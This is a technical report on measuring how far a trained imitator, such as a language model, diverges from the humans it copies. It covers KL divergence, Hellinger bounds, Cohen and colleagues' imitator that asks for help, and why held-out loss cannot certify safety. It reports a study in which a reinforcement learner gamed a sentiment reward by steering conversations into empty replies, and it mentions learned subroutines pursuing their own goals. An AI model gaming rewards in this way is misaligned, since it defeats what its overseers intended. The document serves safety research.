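# Measuring how far a trained imitator is from the humans it imitates

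## Imitation, cross-entropy and divergence

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of someone else acting. Engineers have applied it to self-driving cars, helicopter flight and video games, and language models that learn to predict the next word of human writing are also imitation learners. The usual aim is competence, but some AI safety researchers want a system that behaves so much like a trusted person that it will hardly ever do what the person would never do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove a result of this kind for an idealised learner that hands decisions back to the human when it is unsure. If an event would have been extremely unlikely with the human acting the whole time, they can bound its probability with the learner acting instead.

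Arguments of this sort require a numerical measure of how close the system is to the person. Suppose a company has trained a neural network to predict what its staff write to customers, and someone wants to know how far the network's behaviour is from theirs. Information theory defines quantities that make this question precise.

The *demonstrator* is the human, or population of humans, whose behaviour the network copies. The *imitator* is the trained network. Both act in steps, and for a language model each step is a *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next step, given everything so far. An *episode* is one complete run of behaviour, such as a conversation; the worked examples use episodes of 10,000 tokens. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities the policy assigns to its steps, so each policy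 determines a distribution over episodes. P is the demonstrator's distribution and Q is the imitator's. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) defines a language model in the same way.

A neural network computes these probabilities at each step, but for a person they are an idealisation. P describes how often the demonstrator would take each step if the same history recurred many times, where the history includes only what the imitator also sees. Any other influence on the demonstrator, such as what else was on their mind that day, counts as chance.

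### One choice among three replies

Suppose a customer asks for a refund, and the employee either grants it, refuses it or asks for a receipt. The imitator's probabilities for these responses are slightly wrong. The *surprise* of an outcome is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, measured in *nats*. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Reply | Demonstrator (P) | Imitator (Q) | Surprise under P | Surprise under Q |
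|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.357 | 0.511 |
| Refuse | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.609 | 1.386 |
| Ask for a receipt | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.303 | 1.897 |

The *entropy* of the demonstrator, H(P), is the average surprise of the employee's replies to someone who knows P exactly:

0.70 × 0.357 + 0.20 × 1.609 + 0.10 × 2.303 = 0.802 nats.

The *cross-entropy* is the average surprise of the same replies under the imitator's probabilities. The weights are still the employee's, because it is the employee who is replying:

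0.70 × 0.511 + 0.20 × 1.386 + 0.10 × 1.897 = 0.825 nats.

With another decimal place the two figures are 0.8018 and 0.8245, and the gap between them is 0.0227 nats. This gap is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from P to Q, or *forward KL divergence*, with the formula

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)].

That the gap and the formula agree takes one line of algebra. For any reply x, the surprise under Q splits into two parts, ln [1/Q(x)] = ln [1/P(x)] + ln [P(x)/Q(x)]. Averaging both sides over what the demonstrator does gives

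cross-entropy = H(P) + KL(P||Q).

Single terms of the divergence can be negative. In the example, "refuse" contributes −0.045 because the imitator gives refusals a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The sum is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* proves from the convexity of x ln x. The divergence is infinite if the imitator gives probability zero to anything the demonstrator sometimes does. Exchanging P and Q gives the *reverse KL divergence*, KL(Q||P), which averages over what the imitator does. In the example it is 0.0241 nats, close to the forward figure, but the two can differ greatly, and a safety guarantee may depend on which of them is small.

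The cross-entropy is the only one of the three terms in the decomposition that can be observed directly. To estimate it, an evaluator takes replies the employee actually gave, preferably ones not used in training, finds the probability the network assigned to each, and averages the surprises. The evaluator does not need to know P. The average is the "loss" that developers report for language models and that training reduces. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that minimising it amounts to maximum-likelihood estimation of the demonstrator's distribution over whole episodes.

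Estimating the entropy would require the same procedure with P in place of Q, but the evaluator cannot read the probabilities under P from the records. A record shows that the employee refused a refund, but not that the chance of a refusal was 20 per cent.

### From one step to a whole episode

A guarantee about behaviour has to cover everything that happens in an episode, and a small average error per step may not be enough. KL divergence has a property that makes the passage from steps to episodes simple. The probability of an episode is a product of step probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio P/Q for the episode is a sum of logarithms, one for each step. Averaging over the demonstrator's episodes gives the *chain rule*:

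KL(P||Q) for a whole episode is the sum, over all steps t, of the average of KL(P(next step | history) || Q(next step | history)), where the histories before step t are drawn from P.

Steps taken by neither the imitator nor the person it imitates, such as the customer's messages, add nothing to the sum, because their probabilities given the history are the same whoever is replying. KL is one of the f-divergences, which measure difference by averaging a convex function of the probability ratio, and it is the only one with a chain rule of this simple form, according to the course notes *f-Divergence*.

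Suppose the refund conversation has a second reply, where the imitator's divergence is 0.01 nats if the employee granted the refund, 0.05 if they refused it and 0.20 if they asked for a receipt. The second reply adds 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.037 nats, bringing the divergence of the whole conversation to about 0.060 nats.

That sum weights each history by the demonstrator's probability of producing it. The imitator asks for a receipt 15 per cent of the time and the employee 10 per cent, so the badly copied situation comes up 1.5 times as often in the imitator's own conversations as in the employee's. A history that the employee would never produce has weight zero, so the forward divergence does not measure what the imitator does after it. Researchers in imitation learning have long worried about this problem. As Foster and colleagues describe it, small early deviations lead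 the learner into situations where it imitates less accurately and so deviates further. Cohen and colleagues cite a classical bound in which an error rate of ε per action, measured along the demonstrator's histories, becomes an error of up to T²ε over an episode of T steps when the learner acts by itself, which multiplies ε by up to a hundred million when T is 10,000.

### Total variation and Hellinger distance

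The divergence of the whole episode still limits how often the imitator can stray, through a second measure. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For a single refund request, the difference is largest for "grant", which has probabilities of 0.70 and 0.60, so the distance is 0.10. It also equals half the sum of the absolute differences in the table.

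Total variation distance is the easiest of these measures to use in a safety argument. If the demonstrator causes any given disaster with probability p, the imitator causes it with probability at most p plus the distance. The histories that no demonstrator would produce have total probability zero under P, so the imitator enters one of them with probability at most the distance, but the bound does not limit what it does after that.

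*Pinsker's inequality* connects the two measures:

total variation ≤ √(KL / 2).

In the example the right-hand side is √(0.0227 / 2) = 0.107, just above the true value of 0.10. Total variation is symmetric, so the bound holds with the KL divergence taken in either direction. Because of the square root, the divergence must fall by a factor of a hundred to make the bound ten times smaller.

Over long episodes the bound stops being informative, because an imitator that looks nearly right at every step can be completely distinguishable over the whole episode. If the employee faces the same refund decision 10,000 times, independently, and the imitator is slightly wrong each time as before, the chain rule gives a divergence of 227 nats. Pinsker's inequality is uninformative from 2 nats upward, where its right-hand side reaches 1. For that range, *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown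 Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, by which total variation is at most √(1 − exp(−KL)). At 227 nats this bound is also indistinguishable from 1. A tighter inequality would not help, because the true total variation is close to 1 as well. The employee will grant about 7,000 refunds and the imitator about 6,000, each give or take some 50, so anyone who counts the refunds can tell which is which.

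The third measure is the *Hellinger distance*, whose square is

Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))².

Some authors halve this sum, but this report uses the full sum, as Foster and colleagues do. In the refund example it is 0.0117. The squared Hellinger distance is never larger than the KL divergence, because ln t ≤ t − 1. Setting t = √(Q(x)/P(x)) and averaging under P gives KL(P||Q) ≥ 2 − 2 Σ √(P(x)Q(x)), and the right-hand side is the squared Hellinger distance multiplied out. An upper bound on KL therefore bounds all the other measures.

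Theorists of imitation learning favour Hellinger distance because it stays finite even when KL divergence is infinite. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) calls imitation learning essentially equivalent, in the worst case, to learning the demonstrator's distribution over episodes, as measured by this distance. Foster and colleagues show that if training picks the best-fitting policy from a finite set Π using n recorded episodes, then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared Hellinger distance between imitator and demonstrator is at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

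Measurement is still necessary despite such a theorem, because the theorem assumes that the demonstrator's true policy is one of the candidates in Π, and nobody can confirm that some setting of a network's weights exactly represents a human's policy. The guarantee also requires a very large amount of data. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has up to 2 to the power of 16 billion settings, so ln |Π| is about 11 billion, and guaranteeing a squared distance of 0.01 would take more than two trillion recorded episodes. This is a worst-case figure, and real networks may well come close to their demonstrators on far less data, but whether a particular network has done so has to be measured.

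### The unmeasured term

An evaluator can measure the cross-entropy of a trained network on fresh records of human behaviour, but the guarantee concerns the forward KL divergence, which is that cross-entropy minus the entropy of the human behaviour. Nobody has measured that entropy. In the refund example, a few thousand decisions would be enough to estimate P, and therefore its entropy, by counting. Counting doesn't work for conversations, because almost every history is unique after the first few dozen tokens and the record holds only one human continuation of it.

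Comparisons between models avoid this problem, because both losses contain the same entropy, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. For documents of n tokens, Cao and Vempala state that the difference between two models' divergences is n times the difference between their losses per token. If a new model lowers the loss by 0.01 nats per token, its divergence from the demonstrator falls by exactly 100 nats per 10,000-token episode, but the size of the remaining divergence is still unclear.

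The evaluator also cannot assume that the entropy is negligible or borrow a value from another body of text. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, identifies a language model's minimum loss with the entropy of the output given the input, which scaling cannot remove. This minimum is above zero even for computer code, because many programs with different variable names and formatting meet the same specification. Supplying relevant facts, such as the writer's preferences or the surrounding codebase, makes the human's next step more predictable and lowers the entropy, so each combination of task, population and visible history has its own minimum loss.

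Whatever the humans are like, the divergence is at most the cross-entropy, because entropy over discrete tokens cannot be negative. For a network with a loss of 0.8245 nats per token, this bound is 8,245 nats per episode, which is far too large to support any guarantee. Proving that the demonstrator has a certain amount of entropy lowers the bound by that amount. Certifying that an imitator is close to the humans therefore requires proving that their entropy is almost as large as the measured loss.

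## How small the divergence must be for a safety guarantee

How closely the proven entropy must match the measured loss depends on how small a divergence the safety argument needs. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rebuts six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction, but a numerical guarantee requires a figure for "probably". Theorems by Cohen and colleagues give such figures under very general conditions, but the figures are enormous, and they limit the reverse divergence, whereas training and held-out loss concern the forward divergence. More elementary inequalities give a usable target.

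### An imitator that asks for help

The imitator in these theorems starts with a finite or countable list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each model has a *prior weight*, a positive number for how plausible it is before any data arrive, and the weights sum to 1. A model can be any rule that uses the whole history to assign probabilities to the demonstrator's next action. Cohen and colleagues suggest, for example, a list of all programs that run in linear time, with more weight on shorter ones.

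At each step the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each model's prior weight by the probabilities the model gave to the demonstrator's actions, then rescaling. The imitator's own actions do not count as evidence. It then ranks the models by weight and keeps a *top set*. A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a small number the designers set. For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it, and takes that action with that probability. These minimum probabilities sum to less than 1 whenever the models in the top set disagree, and the imitator hands the decision to the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

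Suppose three models of the refund employee have weights of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, and α is 0.1. The third model is excluded because its weight is less than a tenth of the total. The first model gives the true probabilities of granting a refund, refusing it and asking for a receipt (0.70, 0.20 and 0.10), and the second gives 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The imitator gives each response with the lower of the two probabilities (0.60, 0.20 and 0.10), so it answers alone 90 per cent of the time and asks the employee the other 10 per cent. Counting the employee's own answers, a customer gets a refund with probability 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.67, a refusal with probability 0.22 and a request for a receipt with probability 0.11. None of these is more than 1.1 times the employee's own probability of giving that response.

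In general, while the true model is in the top set, the imitator's own probability for an action never exceeds the demonstrator's. If the imitator asks for help with probability θ, the total probability of any action is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's, so an action the demonstrator would never take has probability zero. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the announcement of the work, presents this as protection against mesa-optimizers, which are learned subroutines that pursue goals of their own. Such a subroutine might corrupt some of the predictions, but the imitator asks for help when plausible models disagree.

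Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a small simulated problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, and a client quits if the recommendations clearly do not follow the client's preferred pattern. There are 531,441 candidate models. Over 20 runs with α at 10^-14, the imitator consulted the agent an average of about 487 times per run, out of roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client quit.

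### What the theorems allow

The theorems assume *realizability*, meaning that the demonstrator's true policy is one of the models on the list. If that policy has prior weight w, it stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w (Theorem 2). The two theorems that matter most for safety also assume that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose it. Otherwise, no imitator could reproduce the course of events.

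Theorem 4 limits the reverse KL divergence over the first t steps, given E. With k possible actions, it is at most

α^(-1) k^(1/3) (24/w + 12)^(1/3) t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).

Theorem 5, "Preserving Unlikeliness", concerns any bad event B in the first t steps. If the demonstrator acting alone would cause B with probability p, then the probability that B happens with the imitator acting, and E holds as well, is at most

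t²s / [ln(t²s / 27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3))]³, where s = k α^(-3) (24/w + 12).

As p shrinks towards zero, so does this bound, though only about as fast as 1 divided by the cube of ln(1/p).

With two possible actions, a prior weight of 0.01 on the truth, α = 10^-4 and 1,000 steps, E has a probability of at least 0.99. In Theorem 4, 24/w + 12 is 2,412, and the cube root of 2 × 2,412 is 16.9. Dividing by α and multiplying by t^(2/3) = 100 gives 16.9 million, and the correction for α/w raises the bound to 17.2 million nats. In Theorem 5, s is 4.8 × 10^15, and the bound falls below 1 only when p is smaller than about e^(−17 million). For any event more likely than that, the theorem does not rule out that the imitator causes it with certainty.

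A cruder argument gives a much tighter bound here. Since θ is at most 1, each step can at most double the probability of a course of events. Over 1,000 steps, B therefore becomes at most 2^1000 (about e^693) times as likely, and the reverse divergence given E is at most about 700 nats. Both bounds follow from inequalities in Cohen and colleagues' proofs. Theorem 4 gives a tighter bound than this argument only after about 1.5 × 10^16 steps.

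The large numbers come from Theorem 1, which limits how often the imitator asks for help by bounding the expected sum of θ³ over all time by s. In the worked case s is 4.8 × 10^15, but over 1,000 steps the sum cannot exceed 1,000 anyway. For the travel agent, the same limit is about 2 × 10^50 if the models start with equal weights, but there were only 487 actual queries, so the method can work far better than its guarantee. Theorem 4's bound grows as t^(2/3), more slowly than the number of steps, so in the long run the average divergence per step tends to zero.

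Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence on α unfortunate and are unsure whether it can be improved. Because α has to be smaller than w, preferably by a few orders of magnitude, the limit on querying effectively grows as the fourth power of 1/w. They argue informally that pre-training can help. The demonstrator acts alone for a while, and the final weights become the new prior. If half the models confidently predict one action and half another, a single observation nearly doubles the weight of the true model. Progress is slow when most models agree with the true model for a long time and drop out one by one.

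Pre-training does not lower the bound enough in the worked case. Even if it raises w to 0.5, with α = 0.005, the bound in Theorem 4 is still about 100,000 nats over 1,000 steps. A stricter safety standard raises the bound, because the theorems do not cover runs in which the truth leaves the top set, and making such runs rarer requires a smaller α. Holding their risk to one in a million with w = 0.01 requires α = 10^-8, which gives a bound of about 170 billion nats.

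### Forward and reverse divergence

Theorem 4 limits the reverse divergence, but ordinary training can be expected, at most, to make the forward divergence small. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of how little one implies about the other.

If a trusted coin always lands tails and its imitator lands heads with probability 0.005, the forward divergence is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats, because the imitator gives tails a probability of 0.995. The reverse divergence is infinite, because the imitator sometimes lands heads, which has probability zero under the trusted coin. It remains infinite for any nonzero probability of heads, even as the forward divergence approaches zero.

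The example proves the paper's Proposition 1, which concerns reinforcement learning, where a system learns to maximise a reward. Developers often keep such a system close to a purely predictive model by penalising the KL divergence from the system to the model. If the system copies the coin that sometimes lands heads, its divergence from that coin is zero, but its divergence from the trusted coin is infinite. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so a system can be close to an imitator that is itself close to a person and still be far from that person.

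In an unfamiliar situation, a well-calibrated imitator has to give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because its training data do not rule them out. Optimising for a reward can then make those actions common if they raise the reward. In the 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues trained a reinforcement learner to play a teacher in 256-token conversations, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The imitator was Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, and the learner could diverge from it by at most 20 nats per conversation. The learner came to say nothing, which led to empty replies that counted as neutral, and it used much of the 20 nats in the first few turns to reach this mutual silence. With a limit of 10 nats, it did the same less completely.

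A total divergence allowance of 10 nats lets the learner turn something the imitator does once in about 22,000 conversations into its regular behaviour. The researchers doubt that a teacher keeps giving empty replies in even one real conversation in 22,000, so the learner was probably further from real teachers than from the imitator. Longer conversations with the same total allowance had at least as large a share of empty replies, even though the divergence per token was lower. Switching to the new behaviour increased the divergence once, and continuing it added almost no more. The researchers therefore recommend considering total divergence rather than divergence per token.

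The imitator that asks for help avoids the problem of Proposition 1. As long as the truth is in its top set, its probabilities never exceed the demonstrator's, so replacing the imitator's probability with the demonstrator's in log(system's probability / imitator's probability) never increases the result. A system within b nats of this imitator is therefore also within b nats of the demonstrator, which is why Cohen and colleagues prefer this imitator. Language models trained in the usual way have no such safeguard. Cohen and colleagues could not test the proposal, because the exact method is intractable and nobody knows how to approximate it well. An ensemble of networks might be a first step, but they are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

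### What each direction implies about a disaster

Forward divergence can still support a guarantee if it is small enough. Let B be a bad event that could occur during an episode, with probability P(B) under the demonstrator and Q(B) under the imitator, and let ε be the divergence over the whole episode. Merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence (the *data-processing inequality*), so if we group episodes only by whether B occurs, the divergence between the demonstrator's and imitator's distributions over those two outcomes is at most ε.

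If the demonstrator never causes B, the forward divergence between the two-outcome distributions is just −ln(1 − Q(B)). Hence

Q(B) ≤ 1 − e^(−ε),

which is slightly less than ε when ε is small.

If the demonstrator sometimes causes B, the squared Hellinger distance gives a convenient bound. It is at most ε, and merging outcomes does not increase it either. One of its two terms is (√Q(B) − √P(B))², so

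√Q(B) ≤ √P(B) + √ε.

The Hellinger distance is symmetric and no larger than the KL divergence in either direction, so this second bound also holds when ε is the reverse divergence.

The reverse divergence yields a further bound for very unlikely events. The two-outcome divergence is Q(B) ln[1/P(B)], plus a similar non-negative term for the episodes without B, minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability Q(B). That entropy is at most ln 2. Dropping the non-negative term and rearranging gives

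Q(B) ≤ (ε + ln 2) / ln[1/P(B)].

The bound goes to zero as P(B) goes to zero, for any ε. If the demonstrator never causes B and the reverse divergence is finite, the imitator never causes B either.

The table gives the largest value of Q(B) compatible with each divergence, found by solving the two-outcome formulas directly.

| Divergence per episode | P(B) | Largest Q(B), forward | Largest Q(B), reverse |
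|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 nats | 0 | 0.0000010 | 0 |
| 10^-6 nats | 10^-9 | 0.0000010 | 0.0000002 |
| 10 nats | 0 | 0.99995 | 0 |
| 10 nats | e^(−1000) | 0.99995 | 0.010 |
| 10 nats | 10^-9 | 0.99995 | 0.52 |

A forward divergence of 10 nats allows an imitator to almost always do things the demonstrator never does. A reverse divergence of 10 nats still rules out anything the demonstrator never does and keeps astronomically unlikely events rare, but it gives little protection against events that have a one-in-a-billion chance under the demonstrator. At a millionth of a nat, either divergence is good enough for most purposes. An evaluator who can learn only about the forward divergence can therefore still get a guarantee, but must show that this divergence is close to zero.

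### The target

Suppose that, over an episode of 10,000 tokens, the imitator must have at most a one-in-a-million chance of doing something the demonstrator would never do. Setting 1 − e^(−ε) equal to 10^-6 gives ε ≈ 10^-6 nats for the whole episode. By the chain rule, this is an average of about 10^-10 nats per token. If the demonstrator would do it with probability 10^-8 instead of never, the Hellinger bound at the same ε limits the imitator's probability to at most 1.21 × 10^-6.

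An imitator would use up the whole allowance if it copied the demonstrator perfectly except for a one in ten billion chance, at each token, of writing a token the demonstrator never would. Small errors in ordinary choices also use it up. If every token were an even choice between two words, giving one a probability of 0.500007 instead of 0.5 would be enough. The imitator of the refund employee diverges by 0.0227 nats per decision, which is 227 million times the allowance for one token.

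This target is still lenient in two ways. It protects against events the demonstrator never or hardly ever causes, but under Pinsker's inequality the probability of an ordinary event could still shift by up to 0.0007. Using that inequality to keep every event's probability within one in a million of the demonstrator's would require 2 × 10^-12 nats per episode, which is 500,000 times smaller than the target. The target also covers only a single episode. Over a million independent episodes the divergences add up to 1 nat, and the chance that the imitator does something forbidden in at least one of them could be as high as 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent.

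The target is sufficient for safety in this sense, but not necessary. KL divergence counts every difference in behaviour, including harmless ones. If the employee opens half of all conversations with a greeting and the imitator opens 99 per cent of them that way, the forward divergence is at least 1.6 nats, more than a million times the target. If the imitator always greets the customer, the forward divergence is infinite. Neither imitator need be any more dangerous than the employee. For a disaster that someone can name in advance, it may be easier to estimate Q(B) directly, but a small divergence also covers disasters nobody thought of. To establish a divergence that small from held-out loss, an evaluator would have to know both the loss and the entropy to about ten decimal places.

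### Guarantees from learning theory

A theorem about training could make such a measurement unnecessary. The natural candidate is Foster and colleagues' upper bound on the squared Hellinger distance, 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n, where n is the number of recorded episodes, Π is the set of candidate policies and δ is the probability that the bound fails. It applies to log-loss behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to recorded actions by minimising cross-entropy.

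The forward KL divergence can still be infinite if the trained policy gives zero probability to a rare action of the demonstrator's that is missing from the records. A small Hellinger distance is enough for safety, since a squared distance of 10^-6 also keeps Q(B) to at most one in a million for any B the demonstrator never does.

The theorem requires 29 million recorded episodes to guarantee that distance with only two candidate policies and δ = 10^-6. With the billion-parameter network of the previous section, it requires about 2.2 × 10^16 episodes, or 2.2 × 10^20 tokens. The length of the episode does not appear in the formula, and |Π| need not grow with length either, because a language model uses the same weights at every step. If each step had a separate rule, ln |Π| would grow in proportion to the number of steps.

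This independence from length depends on realizability, the assumption that some policy in the class matches the demonstrator exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when no policy does. In some cases, the best policy in the class is at squared Hellinger distance ε² from the demonstrator, but next-token prediction returns one at a squared distance of order ε²H, where H is the number of steps, however much data it has. Ignoring constant factors, a class whose best policy meets the one-in-a-million standard over 10,000 tokens could yield a trained imitator at 0.01, which guarantees only one in a hundred. To guarantee one in a million for the trained imitator, the best policy would have to be at about 10^-10.

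For ordinary log loss they also prove that the amplification is at most of order H ln W / δ, where W is the largest ratio of the demonstrator's probability for an action to a candidate policy's. If some candidate gives probability zero to an action the demonstrator takes, W is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Training on several separate parts of the data and then choosing among the results removes the factor 1/δ but not the factor H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that methods that minimise a sum of losses over individual steps cannot avoid the factor H. A weakness of their construction is that the best policy in it is already exponentially close to the demonstrator.

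The data contain enough information to avoid the amplification. A method called the *ρ-estimator* compares candidate policies on whole episodes, using a bounded score so that one badly predicted episode cannot dominate, and it comes within a constant factor of the best policy whatever the episode length. It is impractical for large networks because it has to search for a policy that compares well with every other policy in the class. A fast substitute is also unlikely. Rohatgi and colleagues show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant factor in general, even for a simple family of models with fixed features and adjustable linear weights. With any of these methods, the final guarantee depends on how close the best policy in the class is to the demonstrator, and we can't measure that distance from recorded behaviour any more directly than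 we can measure the trained network's divergence.

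## What held-out cross-entropy measures, and how precisely

The most direct evidence about a trained network is its loss on human behaviour outside its training data. An evaluator sets aside some recorded episodes before training, or collects new ones afterwards, and averages the network's surprise at the tokens the human wrote. This average, the *held-out loss*, estimates the cross-entropy per token. Its *standard error* is the typical distance between this estimate and the value that unlimited data would give. For N independent tokens whose surprises have standard deviation σ, the standard error is σ/√N.

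Published error bars are very wide compared with the target of 10^-6 nats per episode. For Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model, *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) reports a loss of 0.66 bits per byte, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.74. If tokens average four bytes, a 10,000-token episode has 40,000 bytes and the interval for its total loss is about 4,200 nats wide, though evaluating on more text would narrow it.

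### How many tokens the target requires

The amount of text needed depends on σ, which can be roughly estimated from token frequencies. According to *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024), the k-th most common token has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the surprise per token of a predictor that used only these frequencies would have a standard deviation of about 3.3 nats. A network that uses context has lower average surprise, but its surprise is still very high on a few tokens, so 3 nats is a reasonable assumption for σ. If the true value were half that, the evaluator would need a quarter of the tokens, which would make little difference to what follows.

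With a billion independent tokens, the standard error is 3/√(10^9), or about 10^-4 nats per token. Over an episode that is about 1 nat, a million times the target. Reducing the standard error just to the size of the target, 10^-10 nats per token, would take 9 × 10^20 tokens. All eight billion people on Earth, each writing 10,000 tokens a day, would need about 30,000 years to produce that much text.

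Nearly all of this noise comes from the humans' own unpredictability. It comes from each token's surprise under P, whereas the divergence depends only on the log-ratio ln(P/Q). An evaluator who could look up the demonstrator's probability for each recorded token could average the log-ratios directly, and these hardly vary when the imitator is close. To see why, write Q(x) = P(x)(1 + r(x)), where r(x) is the relative error in the imitator's probability for x. If both distributions allow the same tokens, these errors average to zero under P. For small errors,

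ln [P(x)/Q(x)] = −ln(1 + r(x)) ≈ −r(x) + r(x)²/2.

The right-hand side has a mean of half the average of r² and a variance of approximately the average of r², so the variance of the log-ratio is about twice the divergence.

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) uses this relation to estimate divergences between language models, whose probabilities anyone with the weights can compute. For Llama-2-7b and its chat version, a token-level form of the estimate correlated at 0.89 across texts with the divergence calculated from the models' full next-token probabilities.

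The table compares the two measurements for an imitator exactly at the target.

| Quantity averaged | Standard deviation per token (nats) | Standard error per episode with 10^9 tokens (nats) | Tokens needed for a standard error of 10^-6 nats per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise under Q | 3 | 0.95 | 9 × 10^20 |
| Log-ratio ln(P/Q) | 0.000014 | 0.0000045 | 2 × 10^10 |

Twenty billion tokens, or two million episodes, is a feasible amount of text. But the saving depends on knowing the human probability of each token. An evaluator who knew only the exact entropy H(P) could subtract it from the loss, but this would not reduce the noise.

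### Dependent tokens and rare surprises

These calculations assume independent tokens. But some documents are easier to predict throughout than others, so a thousand tokens from one document are less informative than a thousand from different documents. If each document has m tokens and the average correlation between their surprises is ρ, the variance of the overall average is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 10,000 tokens per document, a correlation of 0.001 makes the variance about 11 times larger, so the evaluator needs about 11 times as much text for the same precision. *Clustered* standard errors account for this by treating related observations as a group. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing language-model evaluations, cites a finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones when evaluators sample answers to the same item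 repeatedly.

Rare, extreme surprises are harder to deal with because a token's surprise has no upper limit. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models* clipped the lowest 2 per cent of its log-likelihoods so that extreme values would not dominate the results. That is sensible for mapping models, but a safety guarantee has to include the extreme values.

Suppose the refund employee does something once in 10^11 tokens, and the imitator gives it a probability of e^(−100). This error alone adds about 7 × 10^-10 nats per token to the divergence, seven times the allowance. A sample of a billion tokens has a 99 per cent chance of not including the employee's action at all. The error bar wouldn't show the problem either, because the evaluator calculates it from the same sample.

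### Leaked text, other people and other hardware

Some errors remain no matter how much text the evaluator collects. If the test text, or something close to it, was in the training data, the network may have memorised it, which makes the loss too low and the imitator look closer to the humans than it is.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems with written solutions. By extrapolating from the uncontaminated models, they estimated that the loss on these solutions would level off at 3.594 even with unlimited computing power. A single copy brought almost all the models below that level, and with 316 copies the estimated limit fell to 0.0347. The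 contaminated models lost their advantage in solving the problems when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised the text. Likewise, a contaminated loss can fall below the entropy of the human behaviour, and subtracting the entropy would then give a negative divergence, which is impossible.

Partial overlap with the training text can also bias the held-out loss. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a 50-million-parameter model had a lower loss on held-out text that overlapped heavily with a pool of training text than on clean held-out text. The gap was 0.129 nats when the model was trained on the pool once and 0.579 nats when it was trained on the pool 48 times. A control model not trained on the pool had a gap of 0.074 nats, so the overlapping text was also somewhat easier. If a leak lowers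 the loss on each affected token by 0.1 nats, one affected token in a billion would bias the average loss by the whole allowance of 10^-10.

Statistical tests can detect leaks of whole test sets, but the test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) is much stronger when the training data contain many copies than when they contain few. Recording new behaviour after training has finished is safer. If the employees then repeat stock phrases from the training data, the low surprise is correct, because repeating those phrases is part of how they behave.

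The new records also have to come from the people the imitator was meant to copy. Suppose the evaluator tests the refund imitator on decisions by senior staff, who grant 80 per cent of requests, refuse 15 per cent and ask for a receipt in 5 per cent of cases. The loss falls from 0.825 to 0.711 nats, but only because the senior staff are more predictable. The imitator's divergence from them is 0.099 nats, more than four times its divergence from the employee it was meant to copy. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, found that two random samples from the same corpus gave almost the same pattern of divergences between models, with a correlation of 0.99, but they did not examine what happens when the kind of text changes.

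The evaluator must also score the exact system that will be used. Companies often store a network's weights at lower precision to save memory. Kishino and colleagues estimate that rounding the weights to 8 bits typically moves a model by 0.44 bits per byte, or about 12,000 nats over 40,000 bytes.

Even with identical weights, rounding errors depend on the hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the probability of a model's top token varied between set-ups in a common 16-bit number format, and found standard deviations of roughly 0.002 to 0.005. If two words are equally likely, shifting the probability of one by 0.003 gives a divergence of 1.8 × 10^-5 nats, which is 180,000 times the allowance for one token. The outputs of the same network on two different machines can therefore differ by more than the target allows.

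### What a loss can establish

An evaluator can use the loss to show that a divergence is large, but not that it is tiny. When the evaluator compares two models on the same human text, the entropy cancels, so the gap between their losses, summed over an episode, equals the gap between their divergences. The better model's divergence cannot be negative, so the worse model's divergence is at least as large as that gap.

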